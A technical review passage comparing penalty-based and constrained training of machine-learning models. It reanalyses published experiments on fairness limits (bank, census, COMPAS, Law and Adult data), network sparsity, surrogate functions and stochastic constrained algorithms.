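Ramirez and colleagues adapted their first task from one by Cotter and colleagues. The data are 400 artificial points in two dimensions, split evenly between two classes that a straight line can separate. A linear model must give class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%, although only half of the points belong to it. The penalised method minimises the log loss minus c times that average probability. The penalised and constrained methods both trained for 10,000 steps and used the same grid of 20 values from 0 to 100, as the penalty weight c in the penalised method and as the multiplier step size in the constrained one. The table shows some of the results.

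| Value | Average probability, as penalty weight | Accuracy | Average probability, as step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 99.75% | 59.56% | 96.25% |
| 0.1 | 50.17% | 99.75% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.24% | 99.50% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 74.98% | 74.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.89% | 50.25% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 50.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |

No penalty weight on the grid gave 70%, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five were the smallest, including zero, which never changes the multiplier. At a step size of 0.001, the multiplier had reached only 1.63 when training ended, whereas it settled at 1.83 in most of the successful runs.

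That final value, 1.83, suggests which penalty weight the sweep missed. When the constrained run settles, the slope of the penalised loss with a weight of 1.83 is zero, so penalised training with that weight would probably end at or near the same model. This isn't guaranteed, because the average probability is not convex in the parameters. The grid had no weights between 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find one in that range that works. Two more runs might be enough. Repeatedly halving the interval on a logarithmic scale gives weights of 1.47 and then 1.78, and interpolating between the reported results gives an average probability of about 69% for a weight of 1.78.

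The experiment is stronger evidence that a wide range of step sizes works. The successful step sizes ran from 0.00215 to 100, a factor of more than 46,000. By the same interpolation, only weights between about 1.78 and 1.89 would come within a percentage point of the target. A user who doesn't know where to start is much more likely to guess a good step size than a good weight, at least on a task this easy, where every update uses all the data and plain descent-ascent converges.

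The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence. The penalised model had an accuracy of 74% and an average probability of 75%, while the constrained model had an accuracy of 84.25% and an average probability of 70%. The penalised model overshot the target and lost accuracy as a result, so the ten-point gap comes from the coarseness of the grid rather than from an inherent disadvantage of penalties. Both accuracies were also measured on the training data.

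The penalty is also a weighted rate with no target, which explains the collapse at large weights. A penalty on the shortfall alone, c · max(0, 0.70 − average probability), would be zero once the average probability reached 70%. If the problem behaves like the convex case, training with any weight above about 1.83 would then reach the target. That includes the six largest weights on the grid, though at the very largest, gradient steps might jump back and forth across the target.

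An earlier version of the experiment set the target on the share of points that the model assigned to class 0. The multiplier method reached a 70% share with an accuracy of about 80% at most step sizes. No classifier could exceed 80% at that share, because only 200 of the 400 points belong to class 0, and assigning 280 to it misclassifies at least 80. The comparison with the penalty was uneven, however, because the multiplier method used the true rate while the penalty had to rely on a surrogate.

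The revised experiment uses the same smooth quantity for both methods, but the result no longer guarantees anything about decisions. An accuracy of 84.25% means 63 mistakes. Even if all 63 were class 1 points assigned to class 0, the model would have assigned only 263 points, or 65.75%, to class 0. The constrained model therefore meets the 70% limit exactly on average probability but misses it by at least four points on decisions. A lender with a legal limit on approvals would have to tighten the constraint and train again.

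### The sparsity search

The second experiment concerns the size of a neural network, not its fairness. The network classifies images of handwritten digits, and gates attached to its units can switch off groups of connections during training. Ramirez and colleagues wanted at most 50% of the connection weights to remain active, a share called the model's density. They searched for the penalty weight by bisection, which starts with two values on either side of the answer and repeatedly tries the midpoint, in this case on a logarithmic scale. They stopped when the density was within one percentage point of 50%.

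| Run | Penalty weight | Density | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven runs, two at the endpoints and five to close in on the target. In the original version of this search, Gallego-Posada and colleagues needed at least six runs. They noted that choosing endpoints known to enclose the target had made their search easier, and that bisection is not the best possible search method.

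The number of training runs needed depends on what the user wants. For someone who needs a density of at most 50%, the model at the upper end already qualified, with a training accuracy only 0.02 points below the final model's. The final model, at 50.5%, is over the limit. Overshooting barely reduced accuracy in this task, although Ramirez and colleagues describe it as harmful to performance. In a fairness task it could reduce accuracy considerably, as the probability experiment shows, and a close match to the tolerance would then be worth several runs.

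Gallego-Posada and colleagues calculated the densities of networks that Louizos and colleagues had trained with a penalty, then used those densities as limits for constrained training. One constrained configuration produced networks of similar size without a search. At a density of 10%, the constrained convolutional network's best validation error was 0.56%, against 0.9% for the penalised original. But the average error at the end of training was 1.01%, so the lower figure partly reflects choosing the best moment in the best run.

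The contrast was sharper on larger networks. When the Mila researchers trained an 18-layer network on a set of small photographs, the density of the penalised models stayed above 80% across several orders of magnitude of the penalty weight, then dropped below 40%. The constrained models followed their targets closely. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the researchers ran no penalised models because of the expense and difficulty of tuning. Constrained networks trained there with limits of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% ended with densities of 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%, each slightly over its limit.

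Density is easier to constrain than a fairness gap. The algorithm can compute the expected density exactly from the gates' parameters, without using any data. A fairness gap depends on the model's predictions, and large models usually train on small batches of records. If a batch contains 20 people from the smaller group, one person crossing the threshold changes that group's selection rate by five percentage points. The multiplier then responds to noise as well as to unfairness. The sparsity results therefore show how much work a penalty search can take, but they don't establish that one constrained run would be enough to meet a fairness limit.

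### Results on fairness data

Cotter and colleagues did train classifiers under fairness limits. On bank marketing records, the selection rate of each of five age groups could exceed the overall rate by at most two percentage points. On census income records, the true positive rate of each of four groups had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. On the COMPAS reoffending data, no group's true positive rate could exceed the overall rate by more than five percentage points. The first two models were linear and the third was a small neural network. The table gives test results for the best model saved in each run. A positive violation means the model exceeded its most-violated limit by that many percentage points, and a negative one means it met every limit by a margin.

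| Data | Method | Accuracy | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | No constraint | 90.63% | 1.52 |
| Bank | Surrogate in both updates | 90.45% | −0.47 |
| Bank | True rate for the multiplier | 90.47% | −0.56 |
| Census | No constraint | 85.72% | 5.55 |
| Census | Surrogate in both updates | 85.53% | −3.17 |
| Census | True rate for the multiplier | 85.68% | −0.15 |
| COMPAS | No constraint | 68.91% | 10.82 |
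| COMPAS | Surrogate in both updates | 67.77% | 8.00 |
| COMPAS | True rate for the multiplier | 68.99% | −0.85 |

With the true rate for the multiplier, the models met their limits on all three datasets and lost at most 0.16 points of accuracy. The bank result looks a little less impressive because a trivial classifier is right 88.6% of the time on those records, and the unconstrained model was only two points better. On COMPAS, the apparent gain in accuracy is about one person in a test set of 1,225.

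Of the three papers' results, these come closest to testing constraints on fairness itself, and they show that a constraint can reduce accuracy very little. They can't show that a penalty would have reduced it more, because Cotter and colleagues did not train a classifier with one. They base their case against penalties on the experience of practitioners, who found it easier to state a limit for each goal than to balance several weights that interact.

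For each constrained method, Cotter and colleagues tuned two learning rates in powers of ten, one for the model and one for the multipliers. The unconstrained model needed only the model's learning rate. With three candidates for each rate, that makes nine runs instead of three. They then had to choose among the runs by weighing accuracy against constraint violations on validation data, and they found no perfect rule for doing so.

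### The break-even point

Ramirez and colleagues also timed the two methods, with five runs of each. In the probability task, the median run took 5.40 seconds with a penalty and 5.68 with a constraint, or 5.2% longer. In the sparsity task, the medians were 8.17 and 8.30 minutes, a difference of 1.6%. The constraint adds little work because both methods compute the same gradients, and updating a multiplier takes only a few more operations. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

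If a constrained run costs 1.052 times as much as a penalised one, then s constrained runs are cheaper than p penalised runs when

1.052 · s < p.

One constrained run takes less time than two penalised runs, so using a constraint saves time if the first penalty weight fails. In the sparsity task, the seven penalised runs would take about 57 minutes, compared with about eight minutes for one constrained run.

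The comparison changes if the user must also search for a multiplier step size. Six constrained runs in the sparsity task would take 50 minutes, still less than the bisection, but seven would take 58 minutes and cancel the saving. The comparison depends on whether the user has to try more step sizes or more penalty weights, and the overhead hardly matters here. If both methods need the same search over the model's own learning rate, that search multiplies both totals by the same factor.

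The probability experiment suggests that one or two step sizes would usually be enough. The results of Gallego-Posada and colleagues give reason for more caution. Within each task, one step size worked for a range of density limits, so a user with several limits could find it once and reuse it. But the step size differed between tasks. It was 0.001 for the digits, 0.0003 for a single limit on the ImageNet network, and 0.00003 when each of that network's 48 layers had its own limit. With penalties, however, a user with 48 limits would have to set 48 weights, which bisection cannot do.

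Other settings can also undermine a constraint. In one of Gallego-Posada and colleagues' image networks, an ordinary regulariser was also closing gates. The limit allowed 70% of the gates in each layer to stay open, but about 60% of those in the first layer closed, twice as many as necessary. The model met its limit, so checking the constraint did not reveal the problem. The researchers had to trace the cause and change how the regulariser acted on the gates.

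### Difficulties with constrained training

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Descent-ascent may oscillate or diverge, and damping it adds settings that may need tuning for each new problem. With small batches, the multipliers tend to fluctuate. Constrained training also needs more specialised software than ordinary training. The researchers say that having to retune a method for every problem discourages adoption, and they call for one that works as reliably without adjustment as Adam, a standard training algorithm, does for unconstrained models. They reply to critics that penalised training is just as noisy and non-convex, and only moves the difficulty to choosing the weight. But they accept that a moderately tuned penalty is often adequate when the user wants a reasonable trade-off and has no fixed requirement.

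When Cotter and colleagues trained on COMPAS, error and violations oscillated, and the last model of a run was sometimes poor. With the surrogate in both updates, the last model had a test violation of 10.0 points, barely below the unconstrained model's 10.8, and was less accurate than that model. They therefore recommend saving models during training and choosing among them afterwards, which uses more storage.

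Small groups also made the limits harder to meet on new data. On the census records, the mixture with the strongest theoretical backing exceeded its limit by 1.8 points in training and by 5.6 points on test data, where it did no better than the unconstrained model. One of the groups, black people with high incomes, had only 345 training examples. Cotter and colleagues advise users to expect some overfitting and to leave a margin when they set the limit. A lender who must keep the gap below 0.05 might train with a tolerance of 0.03, but the right margin depends on the data, and finding it can take several runs.

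## Law school and census income data: the Lehigh experiment

Cotter and colleagues met fairness limits with little loss of accuracy, but they trained no penalised classifiers for comparison. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), at Lehigh University, trained both kinds in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. They argue that penalties need extensive tuning and lead to training problems that are hard to solve, while a constraint enforces a chosen tolerance and keeps accuracy high. In their abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, they repeat the claim that constrained training needs only "minimal tuning". Their method combines a surrogate that closely approximates the count of approvals with an algorithm that aims each training step at the limit.

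### The smoothed step

A step function counts approvals by assigning 1 to each applicant above the threshold and 0 to each applicant below it. Khatti and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold. They call this curve the smoothed step and build it with smoothing methods from optimisation research. The curve is not convex, so a solver is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

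The steepness of the curve affects how closely the surrogate ratio matches the actual one. In the loan example, 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 48 of 100 from group B were approved, a disparate impact ratio of 0.60. Suppose everyone approved scored 0.9 and everyone rejected scored 0.1, and let t be the score minus the threshold of 0.5. The standard S-shaped sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), gives about 0.60 for each approved applicant and 0.40 for each rejected one. The group averages are then 0.56 and 0.50, with a ratio of 0.89. A model could therefore meet a minimum ratio of 0.8 on this surrogate even though the lender approved group B at 0.60 times the rate of group A.

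Multiplying t by 50 first makes the sigmoid almost exactly 1 for the approved applicants and 0 for the rejected ones, so the surrogate ratio is 0.60, as it should be. Khatti and colleagues also use a scaling factor of 50. But a sigmoid this steep at the threshold is flat nearly everywhere else. At a score of 0.9, its slope is about one ten-millionth, so only applicants near the threshold contribute much to its gradient.

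### A bound on the true gap

Khatti and colleagues prove a bound on the true demographic parity gap. If the surrogate curve is symmetric about the threshold and its value for every person is within γ of either 0 or 1, then a surrogate gap of at most ε guarantees a true gap of at most ε + γ. For example, with a tolerance ε of 0.05 and a γ of 0.01, the true gap is at most 0.06.

The reasoning is short. Let p and q be the two groups' true selection rates, with p the higher. The surrogate can understate p by at most γp, if it gives each approved person 1 − γ instead of 1. It can overstate q by at most γ(1 − q), if it gives each rejected person γ instead of 0. The true gap is therefore at most

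ε + γ(1 + p − q)

and since p − q is the true gap, it can be no larger than (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). This is slightly more than the published bound, because the published proof doubles the scale of the surrogate without doubling γ. The correction is tiny when γ is small. In the example, it changes 0.0600 to 0.0606.

The condition on the scores is more restrictive. With the scaled sigmoid and a γ of 0.01, it requires that nobody score between about 0.41 and 0.59, but in a dataset of many thousands, some people almost certainly will. If 5% of each group fell in that range, the true gap could be up to about five percentage points larger than the bound. A user could check the condition after training, but anyone with the scores to do that can also count the approvals and calculate the gap directly. The theorem is more useful for explaining why steep surrogates work than for certifying a finished model.

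### Why the covariance has no such bound

The covariance that Zafar and colleagues limited uses each person's distance from the decision boundary, with no upper or lower bound. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is equivalent to replacing the step function with a straight line. One person far from the boundary can therefore outweigh many people close to it.

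For example, suppose group A has 50 applicants at a distance of +1, whom the lender approves, and 50 at −1, whom it rejects. Group B has 99 applicants at −1 and one at +99. Both groups have an average distance of zero, so the covariance is zero and the model meets even the strictest limit. But the lender approves 50% of group A and 1% of group B.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found this weakness in many of the surrogates then in use. They warn that a model can satisfy the relaxed constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair". Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, prove that some earlier surrogates break down when the model is not convex, as with neural networks. The example above suggests how this can happen. If the applicant at +99 did repay, raising that score further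 slightly lowers the log loss, and a flexible model can raise it without changing anyone else's score. Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three replacements, one that reweights the data and two smooth upper bounds. On small fairness datasets, these performed about as well as the best existing methods.

Yao and colleagues recommend surrogates with values between 0 and 1, such as the smoothed step, and prove bounds on unfairness for one they call the general sigmoid. Convex surrogates still appeal to some algorithm designers. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) tests its solvers on reoffending data with a required ratio of 0.9, and uses convex surrogates because the true constraints are not convex. The solver converges quickly with the smooth version, as the theory predicts, but that surrogate equals 0.5 at the threshold and 3.6 for someone with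 a predicted probability of 0.993, so a confident prediction counts as several approvals.

A loose surrogate also requires more tuning. To trace a trade-off curve with the covariance constraint, *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) first trains without a fairness limit to find the largest useful limit, then solves the problem at evenly spaced limits below it. A user who wanted a particular ratio could need several of those runs.

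### One step of sequential quadratic programming

Khatti and colleagues train with sequential quadratic programming, using an algorithm based on one from Curtis, Liu and Robinson (2024), in *Fair machine learning through constrained stochastic optimization and an ϵ-constraint method*. At each step, the algorithm replaces the training problem with a simpler one that it can solve exactly. It approximates the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic function and each constraint by a straight line. It then finds the change in the parameters, d, that solves

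minimise g·d + ½ d·Hd subject to c + ∇c·d ≤ 0

where g is the gradient of the loss, H is a matrix that stands for its curvature, c is the current violation (negative if the model is inside the limit) and ∇c is the gradient of that violation.

The cosine example, minimising cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5, shows how this works. The answer is x ≈ 0.524. The table shows the algorithm's progress from x = 1, with H set to 1 and every step taken in full.

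| Step | x | sin(x) | Change that suits the loss | Largest change the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.841 | +0.841 | −0.632 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.360 | +0.360 | +0.150 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.495 | +0.495 | +0.005 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.500 | | |

At the start, a larger x would reduce the loss, but x already violates the limit. The straight-line approximation of the constraint requires x to fall by at least 0.632, so the algorithm lowers it by exactly that amount. This overshoots slightly because the sine is curved, and the next two steps correct the error. Sequential quadratic programming calculates at each step how far x is from the limit and moves it there, whereas a multiplier method responds to past violations.

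With one parameter and one limit, the constraint alone determines the change. A neural network has thousands of parameters, and the quadratic function determines which of the many permitted changes raises the loss least. Khatti and colleagues' algorithm first solves the problem without constraints. If the result violates a limit, the algorithm tries holding each limit exactly, then pairs of limits, and keeps the best permitted result. After 200 updates, it divides the step size by ten whenever a weighted combination of the loss and the total violation stops falling. These rules have their own settings, but Khatti and colleagues used the same initial learning rate, 0.5, on both datasets.

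### The data and the models

Khatti and colleagues used two datasets. Law comes from a US study of who passes the bar exam, and Adult contains census income records. The protected characteristic is race in Law and sex in Adult. They used 80% of each dataset for training.

| | Law | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 16,638 | 26,048 |
| Larger group | 13,995 | 17,436 men |
| Smaller group | 2,643 | 8,612 women |
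| Positive outcomes, larger group | 92.3% | 30.9% |
| Positive outcomes, smaller group | 72.3% | 11.2% |
| Ratio of those shares | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of the trivial classifier | 89.1% | 75.6% |

The Law model was linear, and the Adult model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Each model trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. In the main experiments, every update used all the records, so 500 epochs meant only 500 updates.

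### How closely the models met their limits

In the first experiment, Khatti and colleagues required various disparate impact ratios and compared them with the ratios the trained models reached. Without scaling, models trained with the smoothed step came close to the required ratio, while models trained with the sigmoid fell well short. With a scaling factor of 50, models trained with either surrogate closely matched the required ratio. The limits began to bind at a ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 on Law and 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult, about where the ratios in the data would suggest.

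This is their best evidence that constraints need little tuning. A user who wants a ratio of 0.8 can ask for 0.8 and get very nearly that in a single run. An ordinary sigmoid did equally well once it was steep enough, so the result isn't evidence for the new surrogate in particular.

All of these ratios come from the training data. Khatti and colleagues say that the test results are similar, and their plots show test accuracy close to training accuracy. But a model that sits exactly at the legal limit of 0.8 in training will fall below it on about half of new samples by chance alone, even if it hasn't overfitted. On Adult, with a test set of 6,513 people and selection rates of around 10%, the measured ratio would have a standard error of about 0.07. A user would therefore need the kind of margin that Cotter and colleagues advise.

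### Constraint only and penalty only

For the main comparison, Khatti and colleagues trained some models with a constraint and no penalty, and others with a penalty and no constraint. Their formula divides the unfairness term by λ, so a smaller λ in their plots means a larger penalty weight in the usual sense. They report three drawbacks of the penalty:

- On Law, raising the weight did not always make the model fairer.
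- The relationship between the weight and the resulting unfairness was not linear, so it was hard to predict which weight would reach a given level.
- Accuracy fell further under strong penalties than under the constraints.

The constrained models became steadily fairer as the limit tightened, and they stayed accurate over a wide range of limits.

The first drawback, the reversals, matters in practice because they can mislead a bisection search. Exact minimisation would rule out reversals in the penalised quantity, so those on Law mean either that training stopped short of the minimum or that the surrogate gap and the true gap moved differently. Khatti and colleagues blame the difficulty of the training problem, which they say gets worse as the weight rises. Their limit of 500 updates may have contributed. The second drawback, nonlinearity, is less serious because bisection needs only a monotonic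 relationship.

The accuracy comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods targeted different quantities. The constraint limited the disparate impact ratio, while the penalty was the square of the demographic parity gap. A ratio of 0.8 permits very different gaps on the two datasets. One can calculate from the reported accuracies and violations that the constrained Law model gave a positive prediction to about 99.6% of the larger group and 81% of the smaller one, a gap of 0.19. The constrained Adult model did so for 10.6% of men and 8.5% of women, a gap of 0.02. A strong penalty on Law pushes the gap towards zero, which is much stricter than a ratio of 0.8, so some additional loss of accuracy is expected. On Adult, a penalty can shrink the gap by lowering the rate of positive predictions for both groups, without improving the ratio. For example, if a model selects 2% of men and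 1% of women, the gap is 0.01 but the ratio is 0.5.

Law is also a poor dataset for measuring accuracy loss. At a required ratio of 0.8, the constrained model was 90.1% accurate, against 89.1% for a trivial classifier that predicts a pass for everyone. The difference is 164 of 16,638 people, 148 of them in the smaller group. Since the trivial classifier meets every limit in the experiment, no sensible method could lose much more than a point here, and a penalised model that fell below 89.1% would most likely have failed to train properly. The required ratio was not demanding either, because the actual pass rates already have a ratio of 0.78.

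Khatti and colleagues also prove that if every small training batch contains fixed numbers of people from each group, the surrogate gap in a batch is right on average. But their penalty squares the gap, and the squared gap in a batch is too large on average. Suppose that both groups have a selection rate of 0.30 and each batch contains 50 people from each. The true gap is zero, but the squared gap in a batch averages 0.0084, as if the gap were 0.09. The noise is smallest when everyone gets the same prediction, so a strong penalty estimated this way would push the model towards a trivial classifier. The main comparison avoided this problem by using all the data at every update, but anyone who trains a large model with this penalty would have to deal with it.

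The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that constraints give close control than that they lose less accuracy. Khatti and colleagues also did not measure the claimed saving in tuning, because they did not count how many penalised runs a user would need to reach a given ratio.

### Two limits at once

Khatti and colleagues also combined two fairness limits, one on disparate impact and one on a measure they call equal impact. They present this as a particular strength of constraints because the second limit adds no penalty weight to tune.

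The Lehigh paper does not define equal impact, but its figures are consistent with a limit on the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates. On Adult, a group's true positive rate is the share of its high earners that the model identifies. If that is the definition, we can calculate how many positive predictions each group received from the reported violations and the group's accuracy, which gives its number of correct predictions. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation for the Adult models with a required ratio of 0.8.

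| Limits | Accuracy | Men | Women | Predicted high income (men, women) | High earners identified (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal impact only | 84.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% | 26.8%, 8.9% | 63%, 54% |
| Disparate impact only | 81.4% | 76.4% | 91.5% | 10.6%, 8.5% | 29%, 50% |
| Both | 75.7% | 69.3% | 88.8% | 0.2%, 0.2% | 0.7%, 0.9% |
| Trivial classifier | 75.6% | 69.1% | 88.8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

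The model with only the equal impact limit was well within it, so its accuracy of 84.6% is probably close to what the network would reach with no limit. If so, the disparate impact limit lowered accuracy by about three points, more than a third of the network's nine-point advantage over a trivial classifier. Women received about as many positive predictions as before, while men received less than half as many, so the model became fairer by this measure mainly by missing more men with high incomes.

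With both limits, the model predicted a low income for almost everyone. Among the 17,436 men, 12,045 have low incomes, so predicting a low income for every man is right 69.1% of the time. The model was right for 31 more men than that. Among the 8,612 women, 7,649 have low incomes, and the model was right for one more woman than if it had predicted a low income for all of them. By the same calculation as before, it predicted a high income for 41 men and 17 women out of 26,048 people. Khatti and colleagues note that combining the limits reduces accuracy, "particularly for Adult", and emphasise that the model satisfied both, but a model that predicts a low income for everyone would also satisfy both.

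The Lehigh researchers write their fairness limits in a way that makes it easier for an algorithm to remove most of a violation by making very few positive predictions. To avoid dividing by a selection rate, they require 0.8 times one group's rate to be no more than the other's. If the rates are 0.20 and 0.10, the violation is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.06. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio is the same but the violation is only 0.006.

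A model can meet both limits with higher accuracy than the trained one achieved. One way to show this is to start with the model that has only the disparate impact limit and replace its predictions for a random third of the women with random ones, each with an 8.5% chance of being positive. Women's selection rate stays at 8.5%, so the disparate impact ratio is still 0.8. The share of high-earning women identified falls from 50% to 36%, and since the share for men is 29%, the ratio of true positive rates rises to 0.8. The altered model meets both limits on average, with an accuracy of about 80.4%. Making predictions worse for women is not a desirable way to achieve fairness, but the result shows that the training algorithm missed solutions almost five points more accurate than the one it found. Khatti and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to penalties.

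A stricter ratio of 0.9 gave a similar pattern. Accuracy was 80.8% with the disparate impact limit, 84.0% with the equal impact limit and 75.7% with both.

On Law, adding the second limit changed the number of people classified correctly by about one, because a model with a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 already met the equal impact limit easily. With only the equal impact limit, the surrogate was exactly at its limit, but the true rates were inside it by 0.17. Training therefore enforced a considerably stricter limit than the user had asked for, and the model's accuracy, 89.9%, was slightly lower than with both limits. So even a surrogate designed to be tight can be loose on a particular measure and dataset.

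### Running time

On Law, an average run on a laptop took about 11 minutes with any of the three surrogates. On Adult, it took 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the scaled sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. Two covariance runs take 298 minutes and three take 448, so the smoothed step saves time only if finding the right covariance limit would take at least three runs. The scaled sigmoid looks like the better choice on these figures, since it controlled the ratio about as well as the smoothed step and took a little over half as long.

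Khatti and colleagues acknowledge that constraints slow training slightly, but argue that the savings in tuning outweigh this. Their timings can't show whether that is true, because each is an average over 16 runs that mixes penalised and constrained models, which hides the extra time a constraint takes.

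## US census data: the Prague benchmark of constrained training

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2026) compares three recent constrained algorithms with penalties and with ordinary training. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using records from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The four researchers, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, trained on small random samples, as most users of neural networks do, and listed the settings they tried with the results of each. The Lehigh experiment, by contrast, used all the data at most updates and did not count penalised runs.

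### A limit on differences in loss

The benchmark's constraints limit differences in loss, not in decisions. For two groups, the requirement is

|average loss in group A − average loss in group B| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. The loss already changes gradually with the parameters, so the researchers need no surrogate for a count of positive predictions.

Equal losses don't imply equal selection rates, however. In the Oklahoma data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people have high incomes. A model that predicted every income label correctly and with certainty would have zero loss in both groups and so meet any tolerance, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.101. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 would also meet any tolerance, because its loss is 0.693 in both groups, even though it has learned nothing. The networks in the benchmark start with a loss of about 0.7,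 so they may nearly meet the tolerance before any training.

Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.28, close to the overall share of high incomes. Its average loss is 0.62 for white people and 0.52 for non-white people, whose incomes are easier to predict because fewer of them are high. If a trained model shows the same pattern, it can meet the limit by predicting less well for non-white people, an outcome a regulator is unlikely to want.

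### Three algorithms for small batches

The stochastic ghost method, which Facchinei and Kungurtsev proposed in 2023, resembles the sequential quadratic programming of the Lehigh researchers, in that each step solves a small problem to find the best change in the parameters. It caps the size of the change and loosens the limits where necessary, so that the small problem always has a solution. With a small batch, though, this solution is wrong on average, because it does not depend linearly on the data. The algorithm corrects for this in four steps:

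1. Solve the small problem for a single record.
2. Draw a batch whose size is a random power of two, and solve the problem for the whole batch and for each half.
3. Subtract the average of the two half-batch solutions from the whole-batch solution, and divide the difference by the probability of drawing that batch size.
4. Add the result to the single-record solution, and move the parameters in that direction.

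Over many draws, the corrections add up to the solution for a very large batch, but they are noisy. At the benchmark's setting, about 1% of steps draw a batch of 1,024 records or more, and the algorithm multiplies the difference computed from a batch of 1,024 by about 250.

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian comes from Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu (2025), in *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints*. It adds an anchor, a lagging copy of the parameters, to the augmented Lagrangian that Ramirez and colleagues describe. At each step, the algorithm updates the multiplier from a sample, then moves the parameters to lower the augmented Lagrangian, with an extra pull towards the anchor. Finally, it moves the anchor part of the way towards the parameters. For example, with the benchmark's settings, if a parameter is at 0.60 and its anchor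 is at 0.50, the pull adds a slope of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 towards the anchor, and the anchor moves to 0.55. Without the pull, the method is a plain augmented Lagrangian, which the researchers also tested.

The quadratic term's gradient is the violation multiplied by its slope. The algorithm estimates these two factors from separate samples, so their product is right on average. This avoids the bias in the Lehigh penalty, which squares a noisy gap from a single batch.

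The switching subgradient method, which Huang and Lin proposed in 2023, has no multiplier. At each step, it measures the violation in a batch, then updates the model to lower the loss if the violation is below a small allowance, and to lower the violation otherwise. The allowance shrinks during training, and the final model is a random choice among those saved along the way.

Noise can easily disrupt this rule. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, then in a batch with 50 people from each of two groups, the difference between the groups' average losses varies by about 0.1 by chance. With a tolerance of 0.005, the batch would fail the check at most steps even if the groups' true average losses were equal, and the algorithm would rarely take a step to reduce the loss.

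### The missing guarantee

Kliachkin and colleagues state that there is "no algorithm with guarantees for such a general setting". In this setting, the neural network's loss is not convex and has kinks where its slope jumps, and the algorithm can only estimate the constraints from samples. Each existing proof covers only part of the setting. The proof for the stochastic ghost method assumes a smooth loss and smooth constraints. Huang and colleagues assume a smooth loss and linear constraints. The proof for the switching method allows kinks, but only in functions that become convex after adding a large enough multiple of the squared parameters.

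A follow-up paper, *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with only two parameters on which these methods fail. It uses a single ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that outputs zero when its input is negative. If the input starts out negative, a small change in the parameters doesn't affect the output, so the loss and the constraint are both flat. The algorithm then never changes the parameters, and the model stays as far from meeting the limit as it was at the start. Gradient training with a penalty would get stuck at the same point, because the penalised loss is flat there too. The lack of a guarantee is therefore not a reason to prefer penalties, but it means that users have to check whether a constrained model has met its limit.

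### Oklahoma: race in two groups

The Oklahoma data cover 17,917 people, whom the researchers divided into white and non-white. They removed race from the features and trained a small network on 80% of the records, keeping 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The tolerance was 0.005. For the penalised models, they used fairret, a library of fairness penalties, to penalise the difference in accuracy between the groups. The constraint had a different aim, and neither method aimed to equalise selection rates.

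The table gives average test results over ten runs. The independence gap measures differences in selection rates. With two groups, it is half the demographic parity gap under the published formula. The separation gap is the average of two results from the same formula, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates.

| Method | Error | Independence gap | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
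| Plain training | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Fairret penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Stochastic ghost | 0.239 | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.114 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian was fairer than the penalty on both independence and separation, but its error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. Its advantage in separation is clear, whereas the differences in error and independence are small compared with the variation between runs. For instance, the penalty's error rate had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points.

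These results can be compared with blind replacement, which changes a random share of the plain model's predictions to "low income". White people are the majority in Oklahoma, so predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for between 26% and 31% of people. Replacing 15% of the plain model's predictions would lower its independence gap to 0.083, with an error of 0.216 to 0.224. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian, with an error of 0.223, did little or no better. It looks better on separation, where matching its gap by blind replacement would give an error of 0.224 to 0.239.

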